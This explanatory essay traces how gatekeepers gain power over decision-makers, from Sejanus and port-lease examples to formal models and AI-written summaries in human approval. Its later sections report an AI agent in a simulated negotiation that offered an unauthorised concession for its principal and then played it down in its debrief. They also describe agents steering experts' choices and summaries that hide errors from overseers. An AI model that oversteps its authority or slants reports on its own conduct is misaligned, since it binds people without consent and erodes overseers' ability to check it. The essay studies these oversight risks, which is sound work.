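# How gatekeepers gain power by controlling information, signatures and access, from royal courts to human sign-off over AI

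## Gatekeepers, decision-makers and binding decisions

A gatekeeper is a person or thing that stands between a decision-maker and the rest of the world and can let things through, hold them back or change them. Examples include a chamberlain at a royal court, a president's chief of staff, the secretary who keeps a chief executive's diary, and software that sorts a manager's incoming requests. The decision-maker, or principal, is the person or body entitled to make a decision, such as a monarch, a president, a board or a named official. Gatekeepers usually lack that entitlement, but they can end up settling matters that are the principal's to decide by shaping what the principal sees, holding the marks that make a decision binding, such as signatures, or controlling who may meet the principal.

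Researchers mostly use "gatekeeper" for people who control information. Savolainen (2020), in *Manifestations of expert power in gatekeeping*, analysed 40 key studies and found that they mainly credit gatekeepers with superior knowledge of a field and the ability to control or ease access to information. Here the word also covers people who can hold up a matter even if they know nothing about it, such as a porter who decides which visitors go upstairs or a clerk who keeps the official stamp.

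### One decision from start to finish

In an invented example, a port authority has a quay to lease and three shipping firms want it. The port's statutes give the choice to the director alone, so she is the principal.

Before the director can decide, the bids have to reach her. They run to several hundred pages, so an analyst condenses them into a two-page note. He chooses which bid to put at the top and which facts to include. He can mention one firm's late payments and leave out another's, or deliver the note the evening before the deadline, all without writing anything false. People who want to see the director have to go through her secretary. One firm's manager knows that his bid reads badly on paper and asks for half an hour with her, but the secretary offers him a date the following month, after the decision. The analyst's control over information and the secretary's control over access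 don't depend on each other.

The director then makes the choice herself, but a gatekeeper has drafted the question she is answering. Being asked "Do you approve the lease to the firm we recommend?" directs her attention differently from being asked "Which of these three firms should have the quay?" The gatekeeper may also have decided what happens if she doesn't answer by Friday.

At that moment she has only spoken her choice, and the bank, the land registry and the winning firm cannot act on it. They need a lease with her signature and the port's stamp, and the registrar keeps the stamp in his cabinet. He can use it late, insist on a missing form first, or stamp a lease with a clause that she never read. An old definition of authority helps to explain why outsiders' acceptance matters. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) quotes Herbert Simon's definition,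 under which a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does. In general the worker permits this only within a limited range of actions, an "area of acceptance". A worker who obeys on those terms assumes that the order really comes from the boss, and at a distance people rely on a mark, such as a signature or stamp, to confirm this.

Last, others carry out the decision. The harbour master clears the quay and the bank sets up an account for the rent. A messenger can still hold back the lease for a week. The harbour master also has power because he can delay his part, but he isn't a gatekeeper in the sense used here, because he stands between the decision and its effects. The analyst then passes reports on how the letting went to the director, who starts her next decision from them.

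### The three routes

Filtering is shaping a decision by choosing, ordering, delaying or rewording what the principal sees. Custody of an authenticating mark is practical control, whoever formally owns it, over a seal, signature, stamp or digital signature that others accept as proof that a decision is the principal's, or over the means of making one. Control of personal access is deciding who gets the chance to put something to the principal directly. (Access in this sense has nothing to do with permission to use a computer system.)

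Each route leaves different evidence. An auditor who suspects the analyst can compare the bids with the note. To check the registrar, she can compare the director's decision with the stamped lease. To check the secretary, she can compare who asked for a meeting with who got one.

The routes also differ in how much a gatekeeper can do without the director. The analyst and the secretary can only influence her choice, and however slanted the note, no firm gets the quay until she picks one. The registrar can produce a lease that she never granted, and everyone who handles it afterwards will honour it until she finds out. But she will recognise the lease as false if she looks at it, because she remembers her own decision. A slanted note is harder to detect because it doesn't contradict anything she remembers.

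### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their examples, shareholders have limited control over a company's board, while top executives may dominate the board but often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions. They take the idea from Max Weber, the German sociologist of bureaucracy, who noted that officials may have substantial control over the machinery of administration without owning any of it.

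No one in these examples has usurped authority. A principal with formal authority can always reverse her subordinate, but in Aghion and Tirole's account she refrains because he is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers. Suppose the port director has not read the bids. If she rejects the analyst's recommendation, she must choose without knowing the bids and may pick a firm that goes bankrupt. The firm he recommends may be only second best for the port and more convenient for him, but accepting it is still the better bet. So the analyst decides who gets the quay, though he has no authority to lease any port property.

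The analyst has real authority only while both conditions hold. If the director had studied the bids herself, she would choose her own favourite, and if she had learned that one of the firms was paying him, she would have no reason to follow his advice.

Shortage of time also leads people with formal authority to approve what others propose. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the annual report or the thesis if they wait for the documents before getting involved. A principal with formal authority over too many matters likewise endorses many proposals that serve her poorly.

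This is not always a malfunction. Aghion and Tirole argue, using a formal model of how much each side chooses to learn, that when a subordinate has more real authority, he shows more initiative but the principal loses some control. Nor is everyone who decides in the principal's place a gatekeeper. If the statutes gave the port's deputy director an irrevocable right to lease out the smaller quays, he would have formal authority over them and would be the principal in those decisions.

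Control of information explains the analyst's power well but hardly explains the registrar's. Aghion and Tirole's model ends when the party in charge picks a project, and nobody has to check afterwards that the choice is genuine. The registrar has real authority because the bank and the land registry accept his stamp, and he would have it even if the director had read every page. The secretary is closer to the analyst. She may know nothing about the bids, but by turning the manager away she keeps the director from learning anything that only the manager would have told her.

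### Sejanus and the emperor's letters

Writers drew parts of this distinction long before economists did. In *The Annals*, a history of the early Roman emperors, Tacitus blames the decline of Tiberius's reign on Aelius Sejanus, commander of the emperor's praetorian guard. In AD 25 Sejanus, a knight and so below the senators in rank, wrote to Tiberius asking to marry Livilla, the widow of the emperor's son. Tiberius put him off, and remarked in his reply that magistrates and notables were forcing themselves on Sejanus to consult him "on all and sundry" (A. S. Kline's 2017 translation).

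The crowd at Sejanus's door was a sign of his power and also a danger to it. Tacitus explains that shutting these people out would weaken him, while receiving them would give his detractors an advantage. So he set about persuading Tiberius to live in some pleasant place far from Rome. There he expected to control access to the emperor and, because his soldiers carried the letters, much of the correspondence. The older translation by Church and Brodribb, which Classical Wisdom reproduces, has the letters passing through his hands. He also reckoned that an ageing man, weakened by solitude, would soon be readier to hand over the business of empire. Ending the crowded receptions would make him less unpopular, and his real power would grow.

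Controlling Tiberius's visitors would let Sejanus decide who saw him in person, and controlling his letters would at least give Sejanus the means to filter them. The letters alone would have given him less, because people already wrote to Tiberius even when he was in Rome. But in the city Tiberius also had the Senate, streams of petitioners and the chance of hearing something unwelcome, and distance would remove all of these at once. According to Savolainen's modern review, power relationships between gatekeepers and the people subject to them likewise vary with how far those people have other sources of information.

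Tiberius had his own reasons to leave Rome. Tacitus writes that while Tiberius was still wavering, a witness in a trial for insulting the emperor insisted on repeating the insults in full, over cries of protest. Tiberius heard what people said about him in private, and his friends had to calm him. The episode convinced him to avoid the Senate House, and he later left the city. Sejanus was offering to spare him the kind of information that a gatekeeper would want to keep from him.

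The plan Tacitus describes involves no seal. His account is weak evidence of Sejanus's motives, because he wrote around the year 109, more than eighty years after these events, and reports calculations that Sejanus had good reason to keep secret. It is much better evidence that a Roman historian already treated visitors and letters as separate assets, centuries before the German jurist Carl Schmitt made access to the ruler the theme of a dialogue on power.

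### Mechanic's secretaries, attendants and inmates

All three routes have rough counterparts in the sociologist David Mechanic's *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), which asks how secretaries, hospital attendants, prison inmates and other people near the bottom of an organisation come to have power in it. Mechanic attributes this power to access to and control over persons, information and "instrumentalities". The paper also considers personal attributes that bear on it, such as effort, interest and willingness to use power, and organisational factors, such as time spent in the organisation, centrality of position and how easily others could replace the person.

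Anonymous German study notes on the revision-card site Buffl summarize Mechanic's argument as a chain in which control over access makes others dependent, and dependence gives power. According to the notes, Mechanic ran no empirical study and based his hypotheses on existing literature, theory and examples. Revision notes are a weak source, but the chain makes sense of his interest in replaceability, since a secretary who is easy to replace has little power over her employer. It also gives a reason to expect long-serving staff to gain power under a newly appointed superior, who depends on them for knowledge of the organization.

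Mechanic's "persons" and "information" are close to personal access and filtering, but his "instrumentalities" covers much more than authenticating marks. The Buffl notes define the word as resources, and the people he wrote about seem to require a meaning that broad, since a hospital attendant or a prison inmate ordinarily has no seal to withhold. An attendant might instead control the linen cupboard or the only working wheelchair. A stamp is also an instrumentality, but if the registrar misuses it, the port acquires a tenant its director never chose, because other people take the stamp as proof of her decision. Linen and most machines, keys and supplies have no such effect on what third parties believe, so this report gives marks their own category and leaves other resources out.

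### An organisation in which AI agents do much of the work

Suppose the port authority now uses AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with tools. The agents read the bids, correspond with the firms, draft the lease and prepare the payments. The authority leaves most of this work to them but reserves certain decisions for named people. Only the director may grant a lease, and only the finance officer may release a payment above a set sum. Each of these decisions needs a sign-off, a human approval without which the proposed action is not supposed to go ahead. The director has the same formal authority as before.

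Her decision still passes through the same steps, but an AI-written summary now replaces the analyst's note. The lease becomes binding through a digital signature, which requires a credential. A credential is a secret or device, such as a password, token or signing key, that lets its holder act in a computer system as a recognised party. An agent that can use the director's signing key is in the registrar's position, regardless of whose key it is under the port's rules.

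The approval queue takes the place of the secretary's diary. It is an ordered list of proposals or warnings waiting for a human decision, with rules on what enters it and what happens if nobody answers. This comparison is less exact than the other two. A queue accepts only written requests, so a manager whose bid reads badly on paper cannot get in by making his case in person. The queue's rules, like the instructions that govern the summary, may also come from someone the director has never met, such as an engineer at the port or at the company that supplied the software.

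Agents can add requests to the queue at any hour and in large numbers. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal endorsed poor proposals because she lacked the time to learn about them. A director with two hundred requests waiting has the same problem, and also approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from too many requests. She can refuse any of them, but she may not notice when she has a reason to.

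## Filtering what the decision-maker sees

The port's analyst can slant his two-page note in several ways, and some are harder to detect than others.

He can leave things out. Suppose he knows that one firm lost a court case over unpaid wages and doesn't mention it. The director could still find the case by reading the bid files. But if he also decided not to ask the firm's bank for a reference, the files won't contain one for her to find.

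A gatekeeper who summarises bids can order them to suit himself. He gives the firm he favours the opening paragraph and its rival a line near the end, where a tired reader skims. An auditor who compared the summary with the bids would find nothing missing.

A gatekeeper can influence a decision by delaying even a complete and fair note, because the director may have time to read it all but not to ring anyone about it.

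Rewording a fact changes the impression it makes. If a tenant was late with two monthly payments in ten years, a gatekeeper can write that the tenant "paid on time in 98% of months" or "has twice failed to pay on time".

The analyst can also limit the options. The director might have preferred to lease the quay for five years instead of twenty, to split it between two firms or to invite new bids. If the note lists only three twenty-year leases, she can study all three carefully and never consider the option she would have liked best.

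An AI system that writes the summary can do all of this too, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Conclusions in place of evidence

Any summary also hides how sure its writer was. Suppose the analyst has seen accounts with gaps, a reference that may have been a favour and a rumour about an unpaid loan, and writes, "The firm is financially sound." In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this uncertainty absorption, which happens when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence.

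The effect grows as a report moves up through an organisation. A clerk is 80% sure that the accounts are reliable and tells the analyst that they are. Taking that as given, the analyst is 80% sure that the firm can pay the rent, and tells the head of department that it can. The head of department is 80% sure that a firm able to pay will stay for the full term, and recommends it to the director as a safe long-term tenant. The chance that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Nobody has lied, but the director hasn't been told about any of their doubts.

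Whoever absorbs the uncertainty gains power, because the people he reports to don't learn of his doubts. The director can disbelieve the sentence about the firm's finances, but it contains no evidence she could dispute, and to check it she would have to redo the analyst's work. Yet she could hardly forbid the practice, because if her organisation passed all its evidence upwards, she would get back the several hundred pages of bids.

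Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2019) report in *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations* that *Organizations* has been cited more than 29,000 times, and that critics have found it too general and some of its propositions obvious. Researchers have tested its claims far less often than they have cited them. Uncertainty absorption is therefore best taken as a good description of something that happens in offices, but it doesn't measure how much power the analyst gets.

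### How often the subordinate's proposal decides

Aghion and Tirole offer a way to quantify it. In their model, a principal and a subordinate investigate the same set of possible projects. Each either learns exactly what every project would bring or learns nothing. The principal learns with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both can raise their chances by working harder, though the extra effort is a burden. At least one project would do serious damage, so someone who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

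Suppose the busy director has a 20% chance of learning the facts about the bids (E = 0.2) and the analyst has a 60% chance (e = 0.6).

| | Analyst learns the facts (60%) | Analyst learns nothing (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Director learns the facts (20%)** | 12%: she picks her own favourite | 8%: she picks her own favourite |
| **Director learns nothing (80%)** | 48%: she approves his proposal | 32%: no lease goes ahead |

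The director decides 20% of cases on their own judgment and adopts the analyst's proposal in another (1 − E)e = 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. The analyst has therefore chosen about seven in ten of the leases that go ahead.

This can still benefit her. Aghion and Tirole use alpha, a number between 0 and 1, for the share of her best possible profit that she can expect from the project he likes best. If alpha is 0.5, his proposals are on average half as good for her as her own choice would have been. Approving them still raises her expected profit, before the cost of her own effort, from 20% of the maximum without the analyst to 44% (0.2 + 0.48 × 0.5).

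The analyst benefits from delay in this model because it lowers the decision-maker's chance, E, of finding out for herself. If a late note cuts E from 20% to 5% and nothing else changes, his proposal decides 57% of cases instead of 48%.

If she studies the bids harder, the analyst will do less research, because the more often she decides for herself, the less his research is worth to him. Suppose his chance of learning the facts is 0.75 × (1 − E), which gives the same 60% when E is 20%. If she raises her own chance to 50%, his falls to 37.5%, and his proposals decide only about 19% of cases. The chance that some lease goes ahead barely rises, from 68% to 69%. If they want the same things, she gains almost nothing from a great deal of extra time. But if alpha is 0.5, her expected profit rises from 44% to about 59% of the maximum, so the extra study may well be worthwhile. This agrees with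 Aghion and Tirole's general result that a principal supervises more when her subordinate's aims are further from hers.

The analyst may also know something at the outset that would make the director's research easier, such as which pages of the bids matter. If she learns the facts, she picks her favourite lease, and he gets a fraction of the benefit his own favourite would have given him. Aghion and Tirole call this fraction beta. If she learns nothing, he gets the full benefit with probability e. He therefore keeps quiet when beta is smaller than e. If e is 60%, he withholds the tip unless her favourite is worth, on average, at least 60% as much to him as his own. An expert subordinate has more reason to keep his superior ignorant than a less capable one does, because he is more likely to get his own choice when she is uninformed.

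### Persuading someone who knows the evidence is slanted

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a gatekeeper can sometimes sway a principal who understands all this, even if he must show her everything he finds.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both kinds of error equally bad, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses what to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness.

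If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He wins the most convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

| Out of 100 defendants | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| **30 guilty** | 30 | 0 |
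| **70 innocent** | 30 | 40 |

Of every 100 defendants, the investigation points to guilt for 60, of whom 30 are guilty. That 50% chance of guilt is just enough for the judge to convict, since the model assumes that she settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

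Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence he shows the judge. If she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With his evidence she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is still right in 70.

This works because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at a single probability of guilt. A result that lowers her belief in guilt from 30% to zero does not hurt the prosecutor, since she was going to acquit anyway. He can therefore sort the cases into two groups, one in which the defendant is certainly innocent and one in which guilt is just likely enough for her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can gain in this way whenever the receiver would not already do what he wants and a small change in her beliefs would not change her action.

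They also prove that the sender can achieve the best result any such scheme allows with a signal that only recommends an action, which the receiver then follows. So when the port's analyst absorbs uncertainty by writing "approve" instead of setting out his evidence, he loses no influence, provided the director knows how he decides what to recommend.

The prosecutor needs to know what the judge believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor is new to the job and knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. That figure fits a wide range of beliefs. If each convicted defendant had an even chance of being guilty and everyone acquitted was innocent, 20% of defendants are guilty. If everyone convicted was guilty and each acquitted defendant had almost an even chance of being guilty, the share could be almost 70%.

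A prosecutor who misjudges the judge's starting belief can lose convictions. Suppose he designs his investigation for a judge who starts out thinking guilt is 30% likely, but she really starts at 20%. A result that points to guilt then raises her belief to only 37%, and she acquits everyone. He can play safe by designing for 20%, but if she starts at 30%, he gets about 48 convictions in 100 cases instead of 60. A gatekeeper who has worked for the same principal for years can judge her starting belief better and has less need to play safe, which is another reason, besides Mechanic's, to think that long service brings power.

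### A computer purchase and a shuttle accident

These models show what a gatekeeper could do. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Andrew Pettigrew tried to measure what a gatekeeper did in a company making an innovative decision, the purchase of a computer. He combined reactive methods, such as interviews, in which people know they are being studied, with unobtrusive methods, such as reading old files, which don't affect their behaviour. The combination suits the subject because a gatekeeper who has slanted a report has good reason to deny it in an interview, but he didn't have a researcher in mind when he wrote papers for other purposes.

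Pettigrew presented data on filtering both within the company and between it and the organisations it dealt with. Filtering between organisations matters in a purchase because a board that hears about suppliers through only one man has no other account to compare with his. Information flowed through the gatekeeper, and he was able to influence the purchase towards the choice he preferred.

Pettigrew argued that gatekeepers have more room to filter when a decision is innovative, because it is more uncertain. A board renewing its coal contract has last year's price and its own experience of the supplier to go on, while a board buying a computer around 1970 often had neither. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, E, the probability that the board was informed, was low. Pettigrew also distinguished the resources that give people power from the tactics they use to exercise it, since someone in a good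 position may fail to use it. His study covers a single decision process, so it is good evidence that filtering can sway a large purchase but little evidence of how often it does.

Information can also go missing without anyone steering the outcome. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the external fuel tank had struck the wing at launch. The accident board's report, as quoted in the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, lists signals that were missing in this accident and in the loss of Challenger in 1986, including "imagery data not obtained", "concerns not voiced" and "information overlooked or dropped from briefings". Managers could not have found the missing images by reading the files more carefully, just as the port director could not have found a bank reference that nobody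 requested.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed organisational barriers that blocked critical safety information and stifled professional differences of opinion. It also described an informal chain of command that had developed outside the organisation's rules. This kind of filtering is harder for a principal to guard against, because she cannot look for the person who benefits.

### What the decision-maker can do about it

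The easiest defence is to assume the worst about anything a report leaves out. Suppose the analyst's note doesn't mention whether his favoured firm pays its rent on time, and the director assumes it always pays late. An analyst who wants the firm to win will then report any better record. He will stay silent only if the firm does always pay late, so her assumption will be correct. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed this kind of reasoning in 1986 and found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker can learn what she needs even from a single interested party.

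To draw a conclusion from the analyst's silence, the director has to know that there is a payment record, that the analyst has seen it and could prove what it contains, and which firm he favours. She will not notice silence about a risk she has never heard of, which is one reason new technology favours the gatekeeper. Her conclusion is also sound only if the silence has no innocent explanation. She asked for two pages, which have to leave out nearly everything, so if she assumes the worst about each missing fact, she will reject all three firms.

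A gatekeeper can lose his influence if the decision-maker distrusts what he does report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a leader who designs a central bank's official report but, with some probability, can replace it with any message she likes. The firm that reads it cannot tell which it has received. The same idea applies to the courtroom example. If the prosecutor can overwrite one report in ten with a finding of guilt, he makes the investigation slightly more honest, so that it wrongly points to 37% of the innocent instead of 43%, and still gets his 60 convictions. Once he can overwrite more than three in seven, even a fully honest investigation cannot make up for it, and he loses his influence because the judge acquits everyone. A gatekeeper therefore benefits from rules that stop him from tampering, so the presence of such rules doesn't prove to a principal that he isn't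 steering her.

Spot checks are better at catching a habit of slanting than a single slanted note. If the director reads the full bids behind one note in ten, chosen at random, and the analyst slants ten notes, she has about a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. If he slants only the note that matters to him, her chance is 10%. Spot checks also fail if he picks the sample, and they can't reveal a test he chose not to run. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, every file the judge checked would contain an accurate report.

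Rival informants can supply what the analyst leaves out. The losing firms, for example, will be willing to tell the director about the unpaid wages. Milgrom and Roberts found that this kind of competition helps a less sophisticated decision-maker when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A second analyst adds little if both analysts work from the same database or hope for a job with the same firm. Rivals also have to reach the director, and whoever controls her visitors may keep them out.

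Adding informants can even leave a director worse informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) starts from two people with different prior beliefs, each of whom expects better evidence to move the other, on average, towards his own view. If disclosing a verifiable fact is burdensome, an informant who expects others to bring the director round has less reason to disclose it and may say nothing. Under some conditions, the director then learns less than she would from fewer sources. If concealing or falsifying facts is burdensome instead, the same expectation gives him less reason to hide anything, and the informants make one another more forthcoming. A director who wants several sources to help her should therefore penalise concealment and make disclosure easy, rather than require a forty-page form for objections.

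She can also set a standard in advance and refuse to go below it. Suppose the judge in the courtroom example will convict only when guilt is at least 90% likely. The prosecutor then has to investigate more accurately to get any convictions, and the investigation that wins him the most wrongly points to only about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge convicts 33 people, 30 of them guilty, and is right in about 97 cases out of 100 instead of 70.

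The standard is hard to keep when he brings her a case at 80%. By her own values she should convict, since she would probably be right. But if he expects her to give way, he has no reason to aim for 90%, and she is soon back to seeing cases at 50%. The standard has to bind her even when breaking it looks sensible, and she has to be able to accept the consequences if he really cannot produce better evidence.

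Aghion and Tirole describe a similar move. If one of the plausible projects would lose the principal money, and the subordinate can prove which one, the principal can withhold her approval until he has ruled it out. The port director could likewise decide never to sign a lease without a bank reference. That rule would get her the document the analyst chose not to request, but only because she knew to ask for it.

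### Why she regards the decision as her own

The director who leased the quay based on a slanted note doesn't feel that anyone pushed her. She compared the firms, changed her mind once and signed. If a newspaper asks why she passed over the second firm, she can give true reasons, but they will all come from the note.

Telling a decision-maker about the filter may not change her mind. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge already knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, and she would convict again on the same evidence because conviction is still a reasonable response to it. Aghion and Tirole's principal, who approves a proposal because her alternatives are worse, is in a similar position. Both would sincerely say they had made the decision, and they would be right in the formal sense.

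She can learn only slowly from experience. Over the next few years she will find out whether the tenant pays its rent, but only from reports that come through the same analyst. She will never learn what the other two firms would have paid, or what the port would have earned from a five-year lease that nobody suggested.

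## AI-written summaries in human approval

An analyst's note summarizes a few hundred pages of bids, which a port director who distrusted him could read over a long weekend. An AI agent leaves a much longer record. Suppose the port's agent spends three weeks on the quay lease, exchanges 900 messages with the firms, opens 400 web pages and rewrites the lease 30 times. Nobody at the port will read all of that, so software condenses it to one page, and the director grants or refuses the lease based on that page.

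Some offices already have this problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the company that makes the Claude models. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there worked six times as many hours as employees, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many of them started building tools to keep track of the agents. Anthropic uses agents far more heavily than most employers, so its figures aren't typical, but they show why nobody reads the full record.

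### From the record to the approval screen

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, uses a web browser to do errands such as ordering food or comparing prices, and gives the user a condensed account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, calls this account a trace. The system writes a line of text for each action, groups the lines under the steps of a plan, and summarises each group. It ends with a "final answer" and a summary of the whole process. The user can open any level and look at screenshots, but eight of the 12 people in the paper's first study wanted to do something else while the agent worked and review the result afterwards.

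Each pass starts from the output of the previous one. If Tuesday's summary drops one firm's condition that the port must dredge the berth, the weekly summary can't restore it unless the software rereads the original messages. The uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described can also happen at every pass.

Even an agent's full log is only a description of what it did. One participant asked the agent to put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online basket. The log recorded three items, and the participant believed it, but the basket held two. Reading the whole log would not have revealed the mistake.

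*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the companies that build the most capable models mostly review cases that other AI systems have already selected and summarised.

### How the summariser differs from a secretary

A human secretary serves one office, but one model may write the summaries for everyone who has to approve a lease. Suppose the director, the finance officer and the port's lawyer each have a secretary with a one-in-five chance of leaving out the dredging condition. If the secretaries work independently, all three leave it out in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If one model with the same one-in-five chance writes all three summaries, and any omission appears in all of them, the figure is 20%, and three signatures give the port hardly more protection on that point than one would.

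The closest evidence on how alike AI-written summaries are in practice comes from *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), in which people helped to design AI agents that would state their preferences for them. The agents' answers to each scenario resembled one another much more than the people's answers did. On a question where people gave widely varying values, the agents' answers clustered around the middle of the scale. The study looked at survey answers rather than summaries, so it only makes it more plausible that the summaries share a blind spot.

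A shared AI summariser is also easier to slant than several secretaries. Someone would have to bribe each secretary separately, but one added instruction can change every later summary. An approver who has never seen the old version of a summary has nothing to compare the new one with.

The other large difference is that the agent often reports on its own conduct, whereas the analyst's note was about other people's bids. An agent that negotiates a lease and then summarises the negotiation is describing its own concessions. *Trilemma* (2026) gives a small example from a simulated company in which AI agents bargain on behalf of staff. Alice's and Carol's agents both had an interest in the same piece of work. To get Alice to drop her claim, Carol's agent offered Alice seats at the company's steering group meetings, and Alice's agent accepted.

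Carol had not authorised the offer, and because she wasn't a member of the steering group, she may not have been able to honour it. Her agent told her about it only in its final debrief, where it described the favour as "cheap" and invited her to "ratify or claw back". The agent offered to scale the promise down if she didn't want to share the details of a review. But by then Alice was expecting the seats, and Carol could withdraw them only by breaking a promise made in her name.

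This happened in one run with one model (qwen3.8-flash), and the agent did disclose the concession, which some human negotiators would not have done. But when it told Carol, it also gave its own opinion that the concession mattered little.

The director is better off in one way than she was with a secretary, because an agent's messages are normally recorded, unlike conversations in a corridor. She can cheaply have a second model summarise the messages again. This helps most if the second model comes from a different developer and works from the original messages.

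### Analysts who followed a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the most direct evidence on how far an agent can steer a professional. In the randomised trial it reports, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin asked professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The Romanian news agency Mediafax describes the trial's design in some detail in *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*.

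The researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in working out causes from data. Fifty used the agent, and 11 chose to work without one. All had to judge whether a fictional farm advice programme had worked and recommend expanding or ending it. They had to decide how to measure productivity, which comparison method to use, whether to estimate the effect for every farm in the cooperative or only for those enrolled, and how to weight the data. The researchers had picked two reasonable options for each decision.

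A coin toss decided which option each agent would favour, and nobody told the analysts. The agents were instructed to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the decisions. If they had ignored the agent, they would have chosen its option half the time on average, because a coin toss decided which option it favoured. An analyst who picks option A with probability p agrees with the agent with probability p when it favours A and 1 − p when it favours B, and these average to one half whatever p is. Shared good judgement therefore can't explain the 86%. Analysts would reach that rate if they adopted the agent's option without question in 72% of decisions and ignored it in the other 28% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86), although real analysts surely fell somewhere between those extremes.

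*ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Obozrevatel, breaks the figure down by type of choice. Analysts agreed with the agent on 92% of choices about the productivity measure, 90% about weighting, 82% about the comparison method and 81% about which farms to cover.

Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything. They switched in 60% of cases when the agent then took the other side, but in only 6% when it took theirs. The 6% is a baseline for how often people changed their minds without any push from the agent, and the agent's opposition raised that rate tenfold.

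The analysts' accounts of their own reasoning were less reliable. In at least one answer, 77% of them used an argument that the agent had already made, sometimes in nearly the same words, and 15% said explicitly that it came from the AI. At the end, 52% of those who answered the questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these people about as much as it had influenced those who credited it with the leading role. A director's sincere statement that she made up her own mind is therefore poor evidence that she did.

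The agents had less effect on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, against 36% of the others. If the coin split the 50 analysts about evenly, that gap amounts to four or five people, which chance alone could produce. The researchers say the effect was smaller because by this stage the analysts had numbers to compare with a stated threshold, a productivity gain of 3–4%. But the agent's earlier advice may already have affected those numbers, since the four choices determined how the analysts calculated them.

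Analysts who followed the agent made no mistake by doing so, because both options were reasonable each time. Those with an agent also finished sooner, in a median of 65 minutes against 90, and three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who worked alone. The researchers warn against crediting the agent with the difference, because the people who chose to work alone had less experience on average. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the choices, though it is good evidence about who settled them.

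The trial could overstate or understate how much an agent would sway someone approving its work. The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure their effect, and they studied one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an ordinary agent may sway people less. But the analysts in the trial had the data and skill to try the other option themselves. A director reading a one-page summary may have neither, and the summary might not mention that another option existed.

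The researchers also worry that several teams using the same model could reach the same conclusion and mistake the model's preference for independent confirmation. They suggest that the agent set out the case for both options and ask for the expert's view before giving its own, and that organisations decide explicitly which choices stay with people. The 60% figure is a reason to think that asking for the expert's view first may not be enough, because analysts who had already formed a view still gave it up more than half the time when the agent disagreed.

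### People checking an agent's work

The trial measured influence where there was no wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with 12 participants each, on whether people notice when an agent is plainly wrong.

Participants in the first study were employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents but had never used Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent at any point. The researchers excluded attempts that timed out or had technical problems, and checked the rest by hand.

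| Task | Attempts | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes for a family | 12 | 10 |

Person and agent together got about half of the attempts wrong. In the recipe task, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the site's appetiser section, though the heading was visible. Only one of the ten lists was fully correct. Three others gave reasonable answers by a route the researchers hadn't expected, and in the last case the participant spotted an error and decided it was acceptable. People often changed their idea of a correct answer as the task went on, so some of the checking could not have been done without them.

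Participants complained that the trace was wordy and repetitive. The second study tested three summaries instead. One showed the agent's process as a flowchart, another added citations to the agent's answer, and a third set out the specification, meaning what the task required. Participants judged whether the answer to a finished task was right. They found the most errors with the specification, which they liked best, and the fewest with the flowchart, which they liked least.

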